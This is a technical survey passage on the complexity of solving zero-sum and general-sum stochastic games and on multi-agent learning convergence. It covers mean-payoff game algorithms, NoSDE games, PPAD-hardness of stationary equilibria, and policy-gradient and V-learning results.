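*The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, Sun and Ye, 2026) proves that a simple method, which changes one action at a time, solves certain turn-based games without chance in $O(n^6 m^4 \log^4 n)$ steps for $n$ positions and $m$ actions. The result covers games in which no cycle of positions contains moves by both players, including chess and Go if a forbidden repetition counts as the end of the game. But Go has around $10^{170}$ legal positions, so even a number of steps proportional to $n$ would be far too many in practice.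 AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero instead estimated values with neural networks and searched only a tiny part of the game.

### What an exact solution costs

For smaller games with known rules, the running time depends on whether the players move in turns or simultaneously and on how close $\gamma$ is to 1. Value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$. When $\gamma = 0.999999$, which takes only six decimal places to write, halving the error takes about 700,000 rounds. An algorithm can therefore be fast for any fixed $\gamma$ and still take exponential time when $\gamma$ is part of the input. The table gives the best known running times for discounted problems in general.

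| | $\gamma$ fixed | $\gamma$ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial | polynomial |
| Turn-based zero-sum game | polynomial | quasi-polynomial |
| Simultaneous-move zero-sum game | polynomial, approximate | quasi-polynomial, approximate |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows at most like a fixed power of the input size $n$. Quasi-polynomial time allows growth like $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$. For $n = 1{,}024$, that is $2^{100}$, compared with $2^{30}$ for $n^3$ and $2^{1024}$ for $2^n$.

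An MDP can be written as a single linear program. No way is known to do this for a turn-based game, because its optimality equations contain maxima for one player and minima for the other. Mei and colleagues credit the polynomial time bound for solving these games with fixed $\gamma$ to Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, who analysed a form of policy iteration.

With simultaneous moves, a computer may be unable even to write down the exact answer as a fraction. Suppose two players each choose up or down. If their choices differ, the maximiser gets 1 and the game ends. If both choose down, it gets 0 and the game ends. If both choose up, it gets 0 and they play again. The value satisfies

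$$v = \operatorname{val}\begin{pmatrix} \gamma v & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2 - \gamma v},$$

so $v = (1 - \sqrt{1-\gamma})/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ this is about 0.760 and irrational, though every number in the game is a simple fraction. In a turn-based game a pair of deterministic policies is optimal, so the values solve linear equations and are fractions whenever the data are.

The quasi-polynomial entries date from October 2026 and rely on the contraction property. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, find the fixed point of any map that is a contraction in the largest-gap distance, the one used for Bellman's and Shapley's operators. Their algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round it works out, for every coordinate, which of two opposite faces it can safely push inwards, and it shrinks each side by an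 eighth. Value iteration makes slow progress when $\gamma$ is near 1, but here the number of shrinking rounds does not depend on $\gamma$. The difficult part is choosing the faces, which the algorithm does by solving problems with half as many coordinates and combining many weak answers by majority vote. For $d$ states and accuracy $\varepsilon$, the total cost is at most

$$\Big(\log \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon}\Big)^{C \log^2 d}$$

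for some constant $C$. This approximates the values of simultaneous-move games. For turn-based games, a close enough approximation also yields the exact solution.

### Mean-payoff games and the OpenAI preprint

The case that took longest to resolve, the mean-payoff game, has no discounting and no chance. Two players move a token along the edges of a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge, and each edge has a numerical weight. One player tries to minimize the average weight per step over an infinite game, and the other tries to maximize it. Both have optimal policies that always choose the same edge at a given vertex. Under these policies the token eventually repeats a cycle, and the outcome is the cycle's average weight.

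Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed pair of policies is optimal, because fixing one player's policy leaves the other with an easy one-player problem. Finding the policies has been much harder. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) called finding a polynomial algorithm a major open problem, and proved that knowing the value of every vertex does not make the policies easier to find, up to polynomial factors. In a discounted MDP, by contrast, the values immediately give an optimal policy.

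*Deterministic quasipolynomial-time mean-payoff games*, an OpenAI preprint of 25 September 2026, gives an algorithm that solves mean-payoff games in quasi-polynomial time without making random choices. The fastest earlier algorithms either took time that grew with the size of the costs themselves, not just with their number of digits, or used random choices and were slower than quasi-polynomial. Dorfman and Zwick cited the preprint in a note added before publication. OpenAI announced a large set of results on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and attributed them to an internal model.

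The release also contained an algorithm, dated 5 October, for turn-based mean-payoff games with chance moves. In *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) state that, for integer rewards and rational probabilities, it finds every vertex whose value is at least 0 in $2^{O((\log(L+2))^2)}$ bit operations, where $L$ is the length of the input. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards lowers every value by that constant, so repeating the algorithm with different constants gives the individual values.

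For games without chance, Lu and colleagues have already improved on the September result. They prove that a game on a graph of size $N$ with $k$ random vertices can be solved in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations. When $k = 0$, the exponent is constant, so mean-payoff games can be solved in polynomial time.

The method starts from a discounted game and keeps a policy for each player. Fixing one player's policy leaves the other player with an MDP, and solving that MDP gives the exact value the fixed policy guarantees. The two guarantees bound the true values from below and above. Each update at least halves the largest gap between these bounds. The possible gaps fall into a limited number of size ranges, whatever the rewards and however close $\gamma$ is to 1, so the gap reaches zero after polynomially many updates. The update uses a construction from another OpenAI preprint on linear programming, dated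 24 November 2026. To return to long-run average rewards, the algorithm chooses a $\gamma$ so close to 1 that the policies optimal for it stay optimal for every larger discount factor. When the number of random vertices can grow with the game, the exponent $2^k$ grows too, and the best known general bound is still quasi-polynomial.

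## Mixed interests: why value iteration fails and equilibria are hard to compute

Shapley's operator works because a zero-sum matrix game has exactly one value, and that value never changes by more than the entries do. Once the agents' interests are mixed, neither fact holds. The obvious extension builds a stage game at each state with a payoff for every agent,

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i(s'),$$

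picks a Nash equilibrium of it, and takes each agent's payoff there as its new value. Fink and Takahashi showed that a stationary equilibrium exists for this procedure to find. Of the rest of the zero-sum theory, Garrido-Merchán writes that "Existence is all that transfers."

At the door, the operator has at least three fixed points, because each of the three stationary equilibria reproduces its own values. It therefore needs a rule for choosing among equilibria, and under such a rule a small change in the current guess can cause a large change in the output. Suppose that the robot that goes first enters a corridor where it may earn more, and that the rule picks the equilibrium with the largest total payoff. If the current guess is that robot 1's corridor is worth 0.01 to it and robot 2's is worth nothing, robot 1 goes first and its value at the door becomes 2.009. If the guess is reversed,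 robot 2 goes first and robot 1's value becomes 1. The two guesses differ by only 0.01, so a contraction with $\gamma = 0.9$ would produce values at most 0.009 apart, but these are more than 1 apart. Banach's theorem therefore no longer applies, and iteration may never converge.

### Nash-Q and its relatives

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, turned this operator into a learning algorithm. Each learner keeps a table of joint-action values for every agent, which means it has to observe everyone's rewards. After each step it updates

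$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s,a) + \alpha \big[ r_i + \gamma\, \mathrm{Nash}_i(s') \big],$$

where $\mathrm{Nash}_i(s')$ is the stage-game equilibrium payoff that replaces Q-learning's maximum.

The convergence proof needs one of two conditions to hold for every stage game that arises during learning. Either some joint action gives every agent its highest payoff, or the game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent loses when the others deviate. The agents must also use that joint action or saddle point in their updates. Team games meet the first condition and zero-sum games the second, so the proof adds little for games with mixed interests. The door example fails the first condition because each robot gets its highest payoff by going first, and they cannot both do so. It fails the second because in every equilibrium at least one robot would lose if the other caused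 more collisions.

Hu and Wellman found that the conditions were not always necessary in practice. They tested Nash-Q on two small grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the first game, which had one equilibrium table, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which had three.

Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed in 2003, replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium. A linear program can find one, but the learners still need a rule for choosing among them, such as taking the one with the largest total payoff. Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning (2001) needs no such rule because it treats every other agent either as a friend, which will do whatever suits the learner best, or as a foe, which will do whatever hurts the learner most. The update uses a maximum for friends and a minimax value for foes, so it always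 converges, though possibly to something that is not an equilibrium. If two robots treat each other as friends, each expects a payoff of 2 at the door, so both go and get $-10$. If they treat each other as foes, they play their security policies and get 0.909 each.

*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) presents all of these methods as one algorithm with different selection rules. This raises the question of whether a better rule would make the algorithm work in general.

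### The keep-or-send game

Greenwald and colleagues built a small game to show that no rule based on stage-game equilibria can do this. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 decides in state 2. The deciding player can keep, which leaves the state unchanged, or send, which moves play to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4.

| | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
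| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each player's deterministic stationary policy is a single choice, so there are four pairs of policies to check. Each player's returns below start from the state where that player decides.

- If player 1 always sends, player 2 gets 5.143 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends.
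- If player 2 always sends, player 1 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by sending, so it keeps.
- If player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets 4 by keeping and 0 by sending, so it keeps.
- If player 2 always keeps, player 1 gets 9 by sending and 4 by keeping, so it sends.

Player 2 wants to copy player 1, and player 1 wants to do the opposite of player 2, so no pair of fixed choices satisfies both. A stationary equilibrium also can't have only one player randomising, because the best response to a fixed choice is strictly better than the alternative. Both players must therefore randomise, and a player randomises only when its two actions are worth the same.

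For player 1, keeping forever is worth $1/(1-0.75) = 4$, so $V_1(1) = 4$. Sending must also be worth 4, so $0.75\,V_1(2) = 4$ and $V_1(2) = 16/3$. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, then

$$V_1(2) = (1-q)\big(3 + 0.75 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3}\big) + q\,(0.75 \cdot 4) = 7 - 4q,$$

which equals 16/3 when $q = 5/12$. The same reasoning for player 2 gives $V_2(2) = 4$ and $V_2(1) = 16/3$. If player 1 sends with probability $p$, then

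$$V_2(1) = p\,(3 + 0.75 \cdot 4) + (1-p)\big(0.75 \cdot \tfrac{16}{3}\big) = 4 + 2p,$$

so $p = 2/3$. This is the game's only stationary equilibrium.

The need to randomise is surprising because the players take turns, and deterministic policies are enough in turn-based zero-sum games. Greenwald and colleagues call these games NoSDE (pronounced "nasty"), for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium".

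### Identical action values, different equilibria

In an MDP, the optimal action values are all an agent needs, because it can pick any action with the highest value. In the keep-or-send game, player 1's equilibrium values for keeping and sending are both 4, so player 1 is willing to randomise. But player 1 has to send with probability 2/3 to make player 2 willing to randomise too, and player 1's action values don't determine that probability.

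Greenwald and colleagues prove that the action values cannot be enough, by finding other games that share them. Add an amount $x$ to player 1's reward for sending from state 1 and to its reward when player 2 keeps. With $x = 1$ these rewards become 1 and 4. The new equilibrium has $V_1(2) = 4$ instead of 16/3, and the drop in the continuation value exactly cancels the extra reward:

$$1 + 0.75 \cdot 4 = 4, \qquad 4 + 0.75 \cdot 4 = 7.$$

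Both players' action values are all the same as before, but $7 - 4q = 4$ now gives $q = 3/4$, so player 2 has to send with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12. An algorithm that stores only the action values therefore cannot distinguish the two games, even if those values are correct. Storing the state values as well might avoid this problem, but Greenwald and colleagues knew of no value-iteration method that used both kinds of value.

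Experiments in *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (Kash, Sullins and Hofmann, 2020) illustrate the theorem. They ran a separate no-regret algorithm in each state of the keep-or-send game, with action values as its rewards. A no-regret algorithm's average reward eventually falls short of the best fixed action's by no more than any chosen margin, however small. With all six algorithms tested, the average action values approached the equilibrium values. Only two algorithms reached the equilibrium policy, in which player 1 sends two times in three. The other four averaged different probabilities, and their current policies kept cycling. The two successes show that the game can be learned by a method that stores more than action values, here accumulated regrets or rewards. Kash and colleagues had no proof that the two algorithms would work in other games, and each learner could see the other's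 current policy.

### Cyclic equilibria

In the keep-or-send game, the value iteration operator can also jump, even though only one player has a choice in each stage game. When player 1's value for sending goes from slightly below its value for keeping to slightly above, player 1 switches from keeping to sending, and player 2's value for state 1 jumps from about 4 to about 6. If value iteration starts from zero, the choices never settle but repeat every five rounds from the first round on, and the values approach a cycle of the same length.

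If the players act out that cycle in reverse order, neither can gain by deviating, because each choice is the best one given what both players will do next. Player 1 keeps for three steps and then sends for two. Player 2 keeps for two steps, sends for two, and keeps on the fifth. For example, player 2 sends on the third step because player 1 will send the turn back on the fourth, which earns player 2 a reward of 3. Player 1 keeps on the third step because, if it sent the turn, player 2 would return it on the fourth and player 1 would earn nothing.

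Greenwald and colleagues call such a repeating sequence of stationary policies a cyclic equilibrium. Throughout this cycle, each player's value at its own state is above 4, which is higher than in the stationary equilibrium, but the players need a shared clock to know which step of the cycle they are on.

Greenwald and colleagues prove that value iteration finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds in any NoSDE game, from any starting values. They then test games with random integer rewards from 0 to 99, deterministic transitions and $\gamma = 3/4$.

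A thousand turn-taking games were generated for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Nearly half of the games in which value iteration failed to find a stationary equilibrium had no deterministic one, and the rest had one that value iteration missed. Value iteration still settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games.

The games with simultaneous moves were harder. On 26% of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight methods (friend, foe, Nash and five correlated variants) reached a stationary equilibrium. Allowing cycles raised the success rate of the variant that maximises the total payoff to about 99%. The 26% is a rough figure because it comes from only 100 games. The trend is more informative, because the more states a game has, the more likely it is that some group of them makes value iteration cycle.

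### What PPAD-hardness means

These failures concern one family of algorithms. Complexity theory asks whether any algorithm could find a stationary equilibrium in polynomial time.

An equilibrium always exists, and a computer can check a proposed one quickly by solving each agent's induced MDP, but finding one is hard. NP-hardness does not fit such problems well, because it usually comes from the difficulty of deciding whether a solution exists. The class PPAD contains problems of this sort that reduce to a problem called End of the Line.

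A network of one-way roads runs between towns. Each town has at most one road in and at most one road out, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated towns. One town is known to have a road out and none in. The line from that town cannot go on forever or run into itself, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find any end of a line other than this known start. A map would make this trivial, but there is only a short program that gives the neighbours of any town. If the towns have 100-bit names, there can be about $10^{30}$ of them, and walking along the line may take far too long.

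A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Nobody has proved that any PPAD problem needs more than polynomial time, but no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for many well-studied problems in the class, such as approximating the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees.

### From Markov perfect equilibrium to correlated play

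Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, showed that approximating a Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Hardness followed from known results, because a game with one state and $\gamma = 0$ is a matrix game, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player matrix game was already known to be PPAD-complete. The new result was that the problem is in PPAD, so having many states makes it no harder in this sense. To prove this, Deng and colleagues treated Markov perfect equilibria as the fixed points of a continuous function, much as Barakat and colleagues do in their existence proof, and showed that finding an approximate fixed point reduces to End of the Line. The problem is therefore very unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply that NP equals co-NP.

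This left two possible ways around the difficulty, since it might come entirely from the matrix games inside the Markov game or from requiring a Nash equilibrium.

Turn-based games test the first possibility, because only one player acts in each state, so solving a stage game just means taking a maximum. *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proved that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is still PPAD-hard in these games.

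Computing a stationary equilibrium of a Markov game remains hard when Nash equilibrium is replaced with CCE, even though a linear program finds a CCE of a matrix game in polynomial time. A stationary CCE draws a joint action from the same distribution at every visit to a state. In a turn-based game only one agent's action matters at a time, so there is nothing to correlate, and a stationary CCE amounts to a stationary Nash equilibrium. In *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) showed that approximating a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard with two players and $\gamma = 1/2$, even when the allowed error is a fixed constant, provided the equilibrium condition must hold from every state. If it has to hold only on average over the starting states, hardness at constant error depends on an unproved conjecture.

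Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, gave a simpler proof with an explicit error of about 0.0006 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. They also found that two-player turn-based games with rational data always have a stationary equilibrium with rational probabilities, like the 2/3 and 5/12 above. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium can have irrational probabilities.

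The earlier hardness proofs for CCE used games in which control alternates between the players. Every CCE in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, so the proofs left open whether the problem stays hard when correlation matters. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, July 2026) instead uses games in which both players affect the rewards but only one, the controller, affects which state comes next. Correlation can make a difference in these games, and computing an approximate stationary CCE is still PPAD-complete, even with two players and two actions each.

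Their proof, like the earlier ones, builds a game that simulates a logic circuit. Each wire becomes a state, and the second player's probability of choosing action 1 there encodes the signal, with at most 1/4 meaning 0 and at least 3/4 meaning 1. The second player earns a reward for matching the controller, and the controller earns one when the second player chooses 1. In a NOT gate from wire $u$ to wire $v$, the controller at $v$ chooses between action 0, which moves to $u$, and action 1, which moves to a final state worth 0.5. If $u$ carries a 1, its state is worth at least 0.70 to the controller, so the controller chooses 0. If $u$ carries a 0, its state is worth at most 0.30, so the controller chooses 1. The second player copies the choice, so $v$ carries the opposite of $u$.

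Circuits like these can feed their outputs back into their inputs, and finding signals consistent with every gate is PPAD-complete. The keep-or-send game is a small example. Player 2 copies player 1's signal, player 1 negates player 2's, and the only consistent signal lies strictly between 0 and 1.

### Why a clock helps

The loops in the circuit come from stationarity. A stationary policy must use the same probabilities at $u$ on every visit, so the value of $u$ can depend on choices that depend on the value of $u$. If the policy may also depend on the step number, the values of $u$ at steps 10 and 11 are different variables, and each depends only on values at later steps.

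Backward induction uses this. It cuts the game off after enough steps that discounting makes the remainder negligible, about 46 steps for an error of 1% of the maximum return at $\gamma = 0.9$, then solves the steps from last to first. At each step the future values are known, so one linear program per state finds a CCE. This is value iteration with every round's policy saved, instead of only the last. The same method finds a Nash equilibrium in turn-based games, where each step takes a maximum over one player's actions, but in simultaneous-move games every step may require solving a hard matrix game.

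The table gives the cost of finding an approximate CCE when the game is known.

| What the joint policy may depend on | Cost |
|---|---|
| The current state | PPAD-hard |
| The current state and the step number | polynomial |
| The whole history | polynomial |
| The current state and a random seed drawn once at the start | polynomial if one agent controls all transitions |

The seed in the last row works like the public coin at the door. It links the agents' choices across states and visits, which a fresh draw at each visit cannot do. When a single agent controls the transitions, as Farina and colleagues point out, no-regret learning finds such a scheme efficiently. That agent alone determines how often each state occurs, and once those frequencies are fixed, every other agent's return is linear in its own policy.

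If computing an equilibrium of a known game is hard, learning one is hard too, because a computer could simulate the game and run the learner on it. The relaxations also make learning easier, at least for CCE. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a CCE whose policy uses a step counter. The number of episodes it needs grows with the size of the largest single action set instead of the number of joint actions. V-learning, in which agents learn separately, produces policies that depend on history.

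### What the hardness results leave open

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result, proved with games built to encode circuits. In the random games of Greenwald and colleagues, at least one simple method found a stationary equilibrium for most games, even with ten states. Hansen and Nie's explicit bound covers errors below about 0.06% of the payoff range, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that is accurate to 1%.

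Special structure can also make the problem easy. Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games with certain reward structures. If one agent controls all transitions and only the others affect the rewards, a stationary CCE is easy to find. The others solve a matrix game at each state, and the controller then solves an MDP.

Before proving hardness, Farina and colleagues looked for a positive result. They tried to recast the single-controller problem as a zero-sum game, so that a contraction like Shapley's might solve it. But the equilibrium conditions linked different states, and the recast problem had solutions that were not equilibria. They leave open whether agents restricted to stationary policies can learn efficiently in general-sum games, with no regret against the best stationary policy in hindsight.

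## Convergence when all agents learn at the same time

Shapley's operator and backward induction compute an equilibrium from a known model before anyone plays, whereas learners have to find one while they play. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) makes the same distinction for zero-sum matrix games, where linear programming finds an equilibrium quickly but does not plausibly describe how players would reach one.

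### Final policies, average play and regret

In a paper's proof, "convergence" may mean that the agents' final policies approach an equilibrium, that their average play does, or only that each agent has low regret.

Regret measures how much an agent lost by not committing to one fixed action from the start. Suppose a game with one state runs for $T$ rounds, $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$, and $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff. Then

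$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(T) = \max_{b \in A_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ u_i(b, a_{-i}^t) - u_i(a^t) \big].$$

An agent has no regret if $\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)/T$ falls to zero or below as $T$ grows. If every agent has no regret, the average joint play approaches a CCE, because a CCE is by definition a distribution of play in which no agent would gain by switching to a fixed action.

Suppose the two robots face the door's reward table once a day, with nothing carried over, and robot 1 goes on odd days and robot 2 on even days. Each earns 1.5 a day on average. Always going would have earned robot 1 only $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$ a day, and always waiting $(0+1)/2 = 0.5$, so its regret is $-1$ a day. The robots' policies never converge, because both switch every day, but their average joint play is the same as with the public coin. If we instead average each robot's policy separately, each robot goes with probability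 1/2, independently of the other, and earns 0.5 a day on average.

In a two-player zero-sum matrix game, averaging each player's policies separately gives an approximate Nash equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per round, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating from the pair of average policies.

### Gradient ascent in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

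Let $x$ and $y$ be the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2. Player 1's expected payoff is $4xy$ and player 2's is $-4xy$. Suppose that both players repeatedly take a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises their own payoff:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4\eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 4\eta\, x_t.$$

After squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

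The squared distance from equilibrium is therefore multiplied by $1 + 16\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta = 0.05$ the factor is 1.04, and the distance doubles in about 35 steps. The table shows two players who start at 0.6 and 0.5. Each average covers all the steps before the one listed.

| Step | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Distance from equilibrium | Average of player 1 | Average of player 2 |
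|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.398 | 0.607 | 0.148 | 0.473 | 0.449 |
| 40 | 0.491 | 0.281 | 0.219 | 0.527 | 0.486 |
| 60 | 0.743 | 0.715 | 0.324 | 0.482 | 0.512 |
| 80 | 0.022 | 0.540 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 0.464 |

At step 86 player 2's probability reaches 1. The policies then keep circling near the edges of the allowed range.

Smaller steps do not help, because the factor is never below 1. They only make the path closer to a closed circle. A single agent that follows the gradient of its own value function with small enough steps improves at every step, because nothing else is changing. Here each player's step would raise its payoff if the other player did not change, but the two steps together move the pair around the equilibrium.

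The averages behave better. Summing the update for $x$ over $T$ steps gives an average $y$ of $(x_T - x_0)/(4\eta T)$. With $\eta = 0.05$, that average has an absolute value of at most $5/T$ until a policy reaches its limits.

A small change to the update also makes the final policies converge. Each player replaces its latest gradient with twice that gradient minus the previous one, which amounts to guessing that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. Methods that use such a guess are called optimistic. In matching pennies with $\eta = 0.05$, this update eventually halves the distance to the equilibrium about every 33 steps.

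### Zero-sum Markov games with two learning rates

In a Markov game with many states, an agent's payoffs in one state include the value of the next, so the stage game at each state changes as the agents learn in other states. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) handles this by making the values change more slowly than the policies. Each agent observes only the state, its own actions and its own rewards. Unlike minimax-Q, the method does not need the opponent's actions, and an agent need not know that it has an opponent.

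Each agent keeps an estimate $q(s,a)$ for each of its own actions and a separate estimate $v(s)$ for each state.

1. In state $s$, the agent picks action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(q(s,a)/\tau)$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how often it picks actions that look worse.
2. After reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves $q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma v(s')$. The learning rate is $\alpha$ divided by the probability of the chosen action, so that rarely chosen actions learn as fast as the others on average.
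3. It moves $v(s)$ towards the average of $q(s,\cdot)$ under its current policy, at a smaller rate $\beta$.

One valid choice is $\alpha = c^{-0.9}$ and $\beta = c^{-1}$, where $c$ counts visits to the state. Because $v$ changes much more slowly than $q$, each stage game stays almost fixed while the agents learn, so arguments from one-state games apply.

Sayin and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability 1, and that a weighted average of each agent's past policies converges to an equilibrium policy. The result requires that $\tau$ fall slowly to zero and that, whatever the agents do, play has some chance of reaching every state from every other within a fixed number of steps. If some states can be reached from others only through certain sequences of actions, $\tau$ has to stay above zero, and the agents end up near an equilibrium. If an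 agent's opponent settles on a fixed policy that uses every action, the agent learns a best response to it.

The theorem gives no convergence rate, and the two learning speeds can take a very long time to separate. With the rates above, $\beta/\alpha = c^{-0.1}$, which is still 0.25 after a million visits to a state. In a simulated game with five states, three actions per player and $\gamma = 0.6$, the estimates nevertheless converged as predicted. Sayin and colleagues also point to an optimistic gradient method from the same year that guarantees a convergence rate for the final policies. When the model is unknown, however, agents using that method must agree to play several steps between updates.

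### Markov potential games

Gradient ascent fails in matching pennies because the players climb different functions. In a Markov potential game they all climb the same one, even if their rewards differ. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define this as a game with a function $\Phi_s$ of the joint policy such that

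$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}}(s) - V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}}(s) = \Phi_s(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi_s(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

for every agent, every state and every change in one agent's policy. In a team game, the shared value function is itself the potential.

If every agent follows the gradient of its own value, the agents together follow the gradient of $\Phi$. With a small enough step size, $\Phi$ rises at every step, and because $\Phi$ is bounded, the steps eventually become small. A joint policy that hardly changes is close to an equilibrium. This is because each agent faces an induced MDP, and in an MDP a policy that no small change can improve is optimal.

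Leonardos and colleagues bound the number of iterations needed to reach an equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ by

$$\frac{16\, n \gamma\, D^2 S A_{\max} \Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\, \varepsilon^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $S$ the number of states, $A_{\max}$ the size of the largest single action set and $\Phi_{\max}$ a bound on the potential. $D$ measures how much more often some policy visits a state than the starting distribution does. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents, but the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ is 100,000 at $\gamma = 0.9$. It also assumes exact gradients and covers the best iteration, not necessarily the last. When the agents estimate gradients from experience, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$.

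Later work improved on several of these points:

- *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the final policies converge, without a rate, under a variant of gradient ascent.
- Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove the explicit dependence on the number of states. They also identify algorithms that converge in both zero-sum and team games, so the agents need not know which kind they are in.
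- Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, bring the number of iterations down to order $1/\varepsilon$, the same as for a single agent, under mild technical assumptions and with exact policy evaluation.

The class of potential games is smaller than it looks. The door's reward table is a potential game if the robots play it once, with a potential of 2 when exactly one robot goes and 0 otherwise. The Markov game is not, because collisions also determine how long the robots stay at the door. A potential has to return to its starting value after any loop of changes. Start with both robots waiting and make these changes:

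1. Robot 1 switches to always going and gains 2.
2. Robot 2 switches to a fair coin on each step and loses 1.
3. Robot 1 switches back to waiting and gains nothing.
4. Robot 2 switches back to waiting and loses 1.818.

The gains add up to $-0.818$ instead of 0. But the door game has an ordinal potential, a function that rises exactly when the deviating agent's value rises. If robot 1 goes with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$, one such function is $-(p - \tfrac12)(q - \tfrac12)$. Leonardos and colleagues still obtain convergence for ordinal potentials, but without a rate.

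Agents can converge to a poor equilibrium. If the robots start at $p = 0.49$ and $q = 0.51$, robot 1 learns to wait and robot 2 learns to go. If they start at $p = q = 0.3$ and follow exact gradients, their policies stay identical and approach 0.5, the worst of the three equilibria.

A Markov game can be a potential game at every state and still be competitive overall. In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, agent A earns 2 in state 0 and agent B earns 2 in state 1, whatever they do. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the state changes exactly when the choices differ. In state 0, agent B therefore wants the choices to differ and agent A wants them to match, as in the game of matching pennies.

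### V-learning

Outside zero-sum and potential games, agents can still learn a coarse correlated equilibrium from a moderate amount of experience. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies games that last $H$ steps. Each agent stores one value for each state and step, whereas Q-learning would store a separate value for each action as well. The agent chooses actions by running an adversarial bandit algorithm in every state, which has low regret even if an opponent sets the rewards. The algorithm's reward is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the next state.

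To learn a CCE with error $\varepsilon$, V-learning needs on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 S A_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for games with mixed interests grew with the number of joint actions. For the ten robots with five actions each, V-learning replaces a factor of 9.8 million with a factor of 5. In two-player zero-sum games the same number of episodes gives a Nash equilibrium, and a correlated equilibrium costs another factor of $A_{\max}$. No method can need fewer than about $H^3 S A_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so V-learning is within a factor of $H^2$ of the best possible for a CCE.

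The agents separately learn a rule for combining their past policies. But to follow it, they must draw the same random episodes from their history, so they need a shared source of randomness after training. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether the agents could do without shared randomness, and whether the policies they play during learning already have low regret.

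### Why no smooth uncoupled rule always finds a Nash equilibrium

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player updates its policy using everyone's current policies and its own payoffs, but not the other players' payoffs. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled rule converges to the Nash equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) presents the argument for a family of three-player games in which all players are indifferent at equilibrium.

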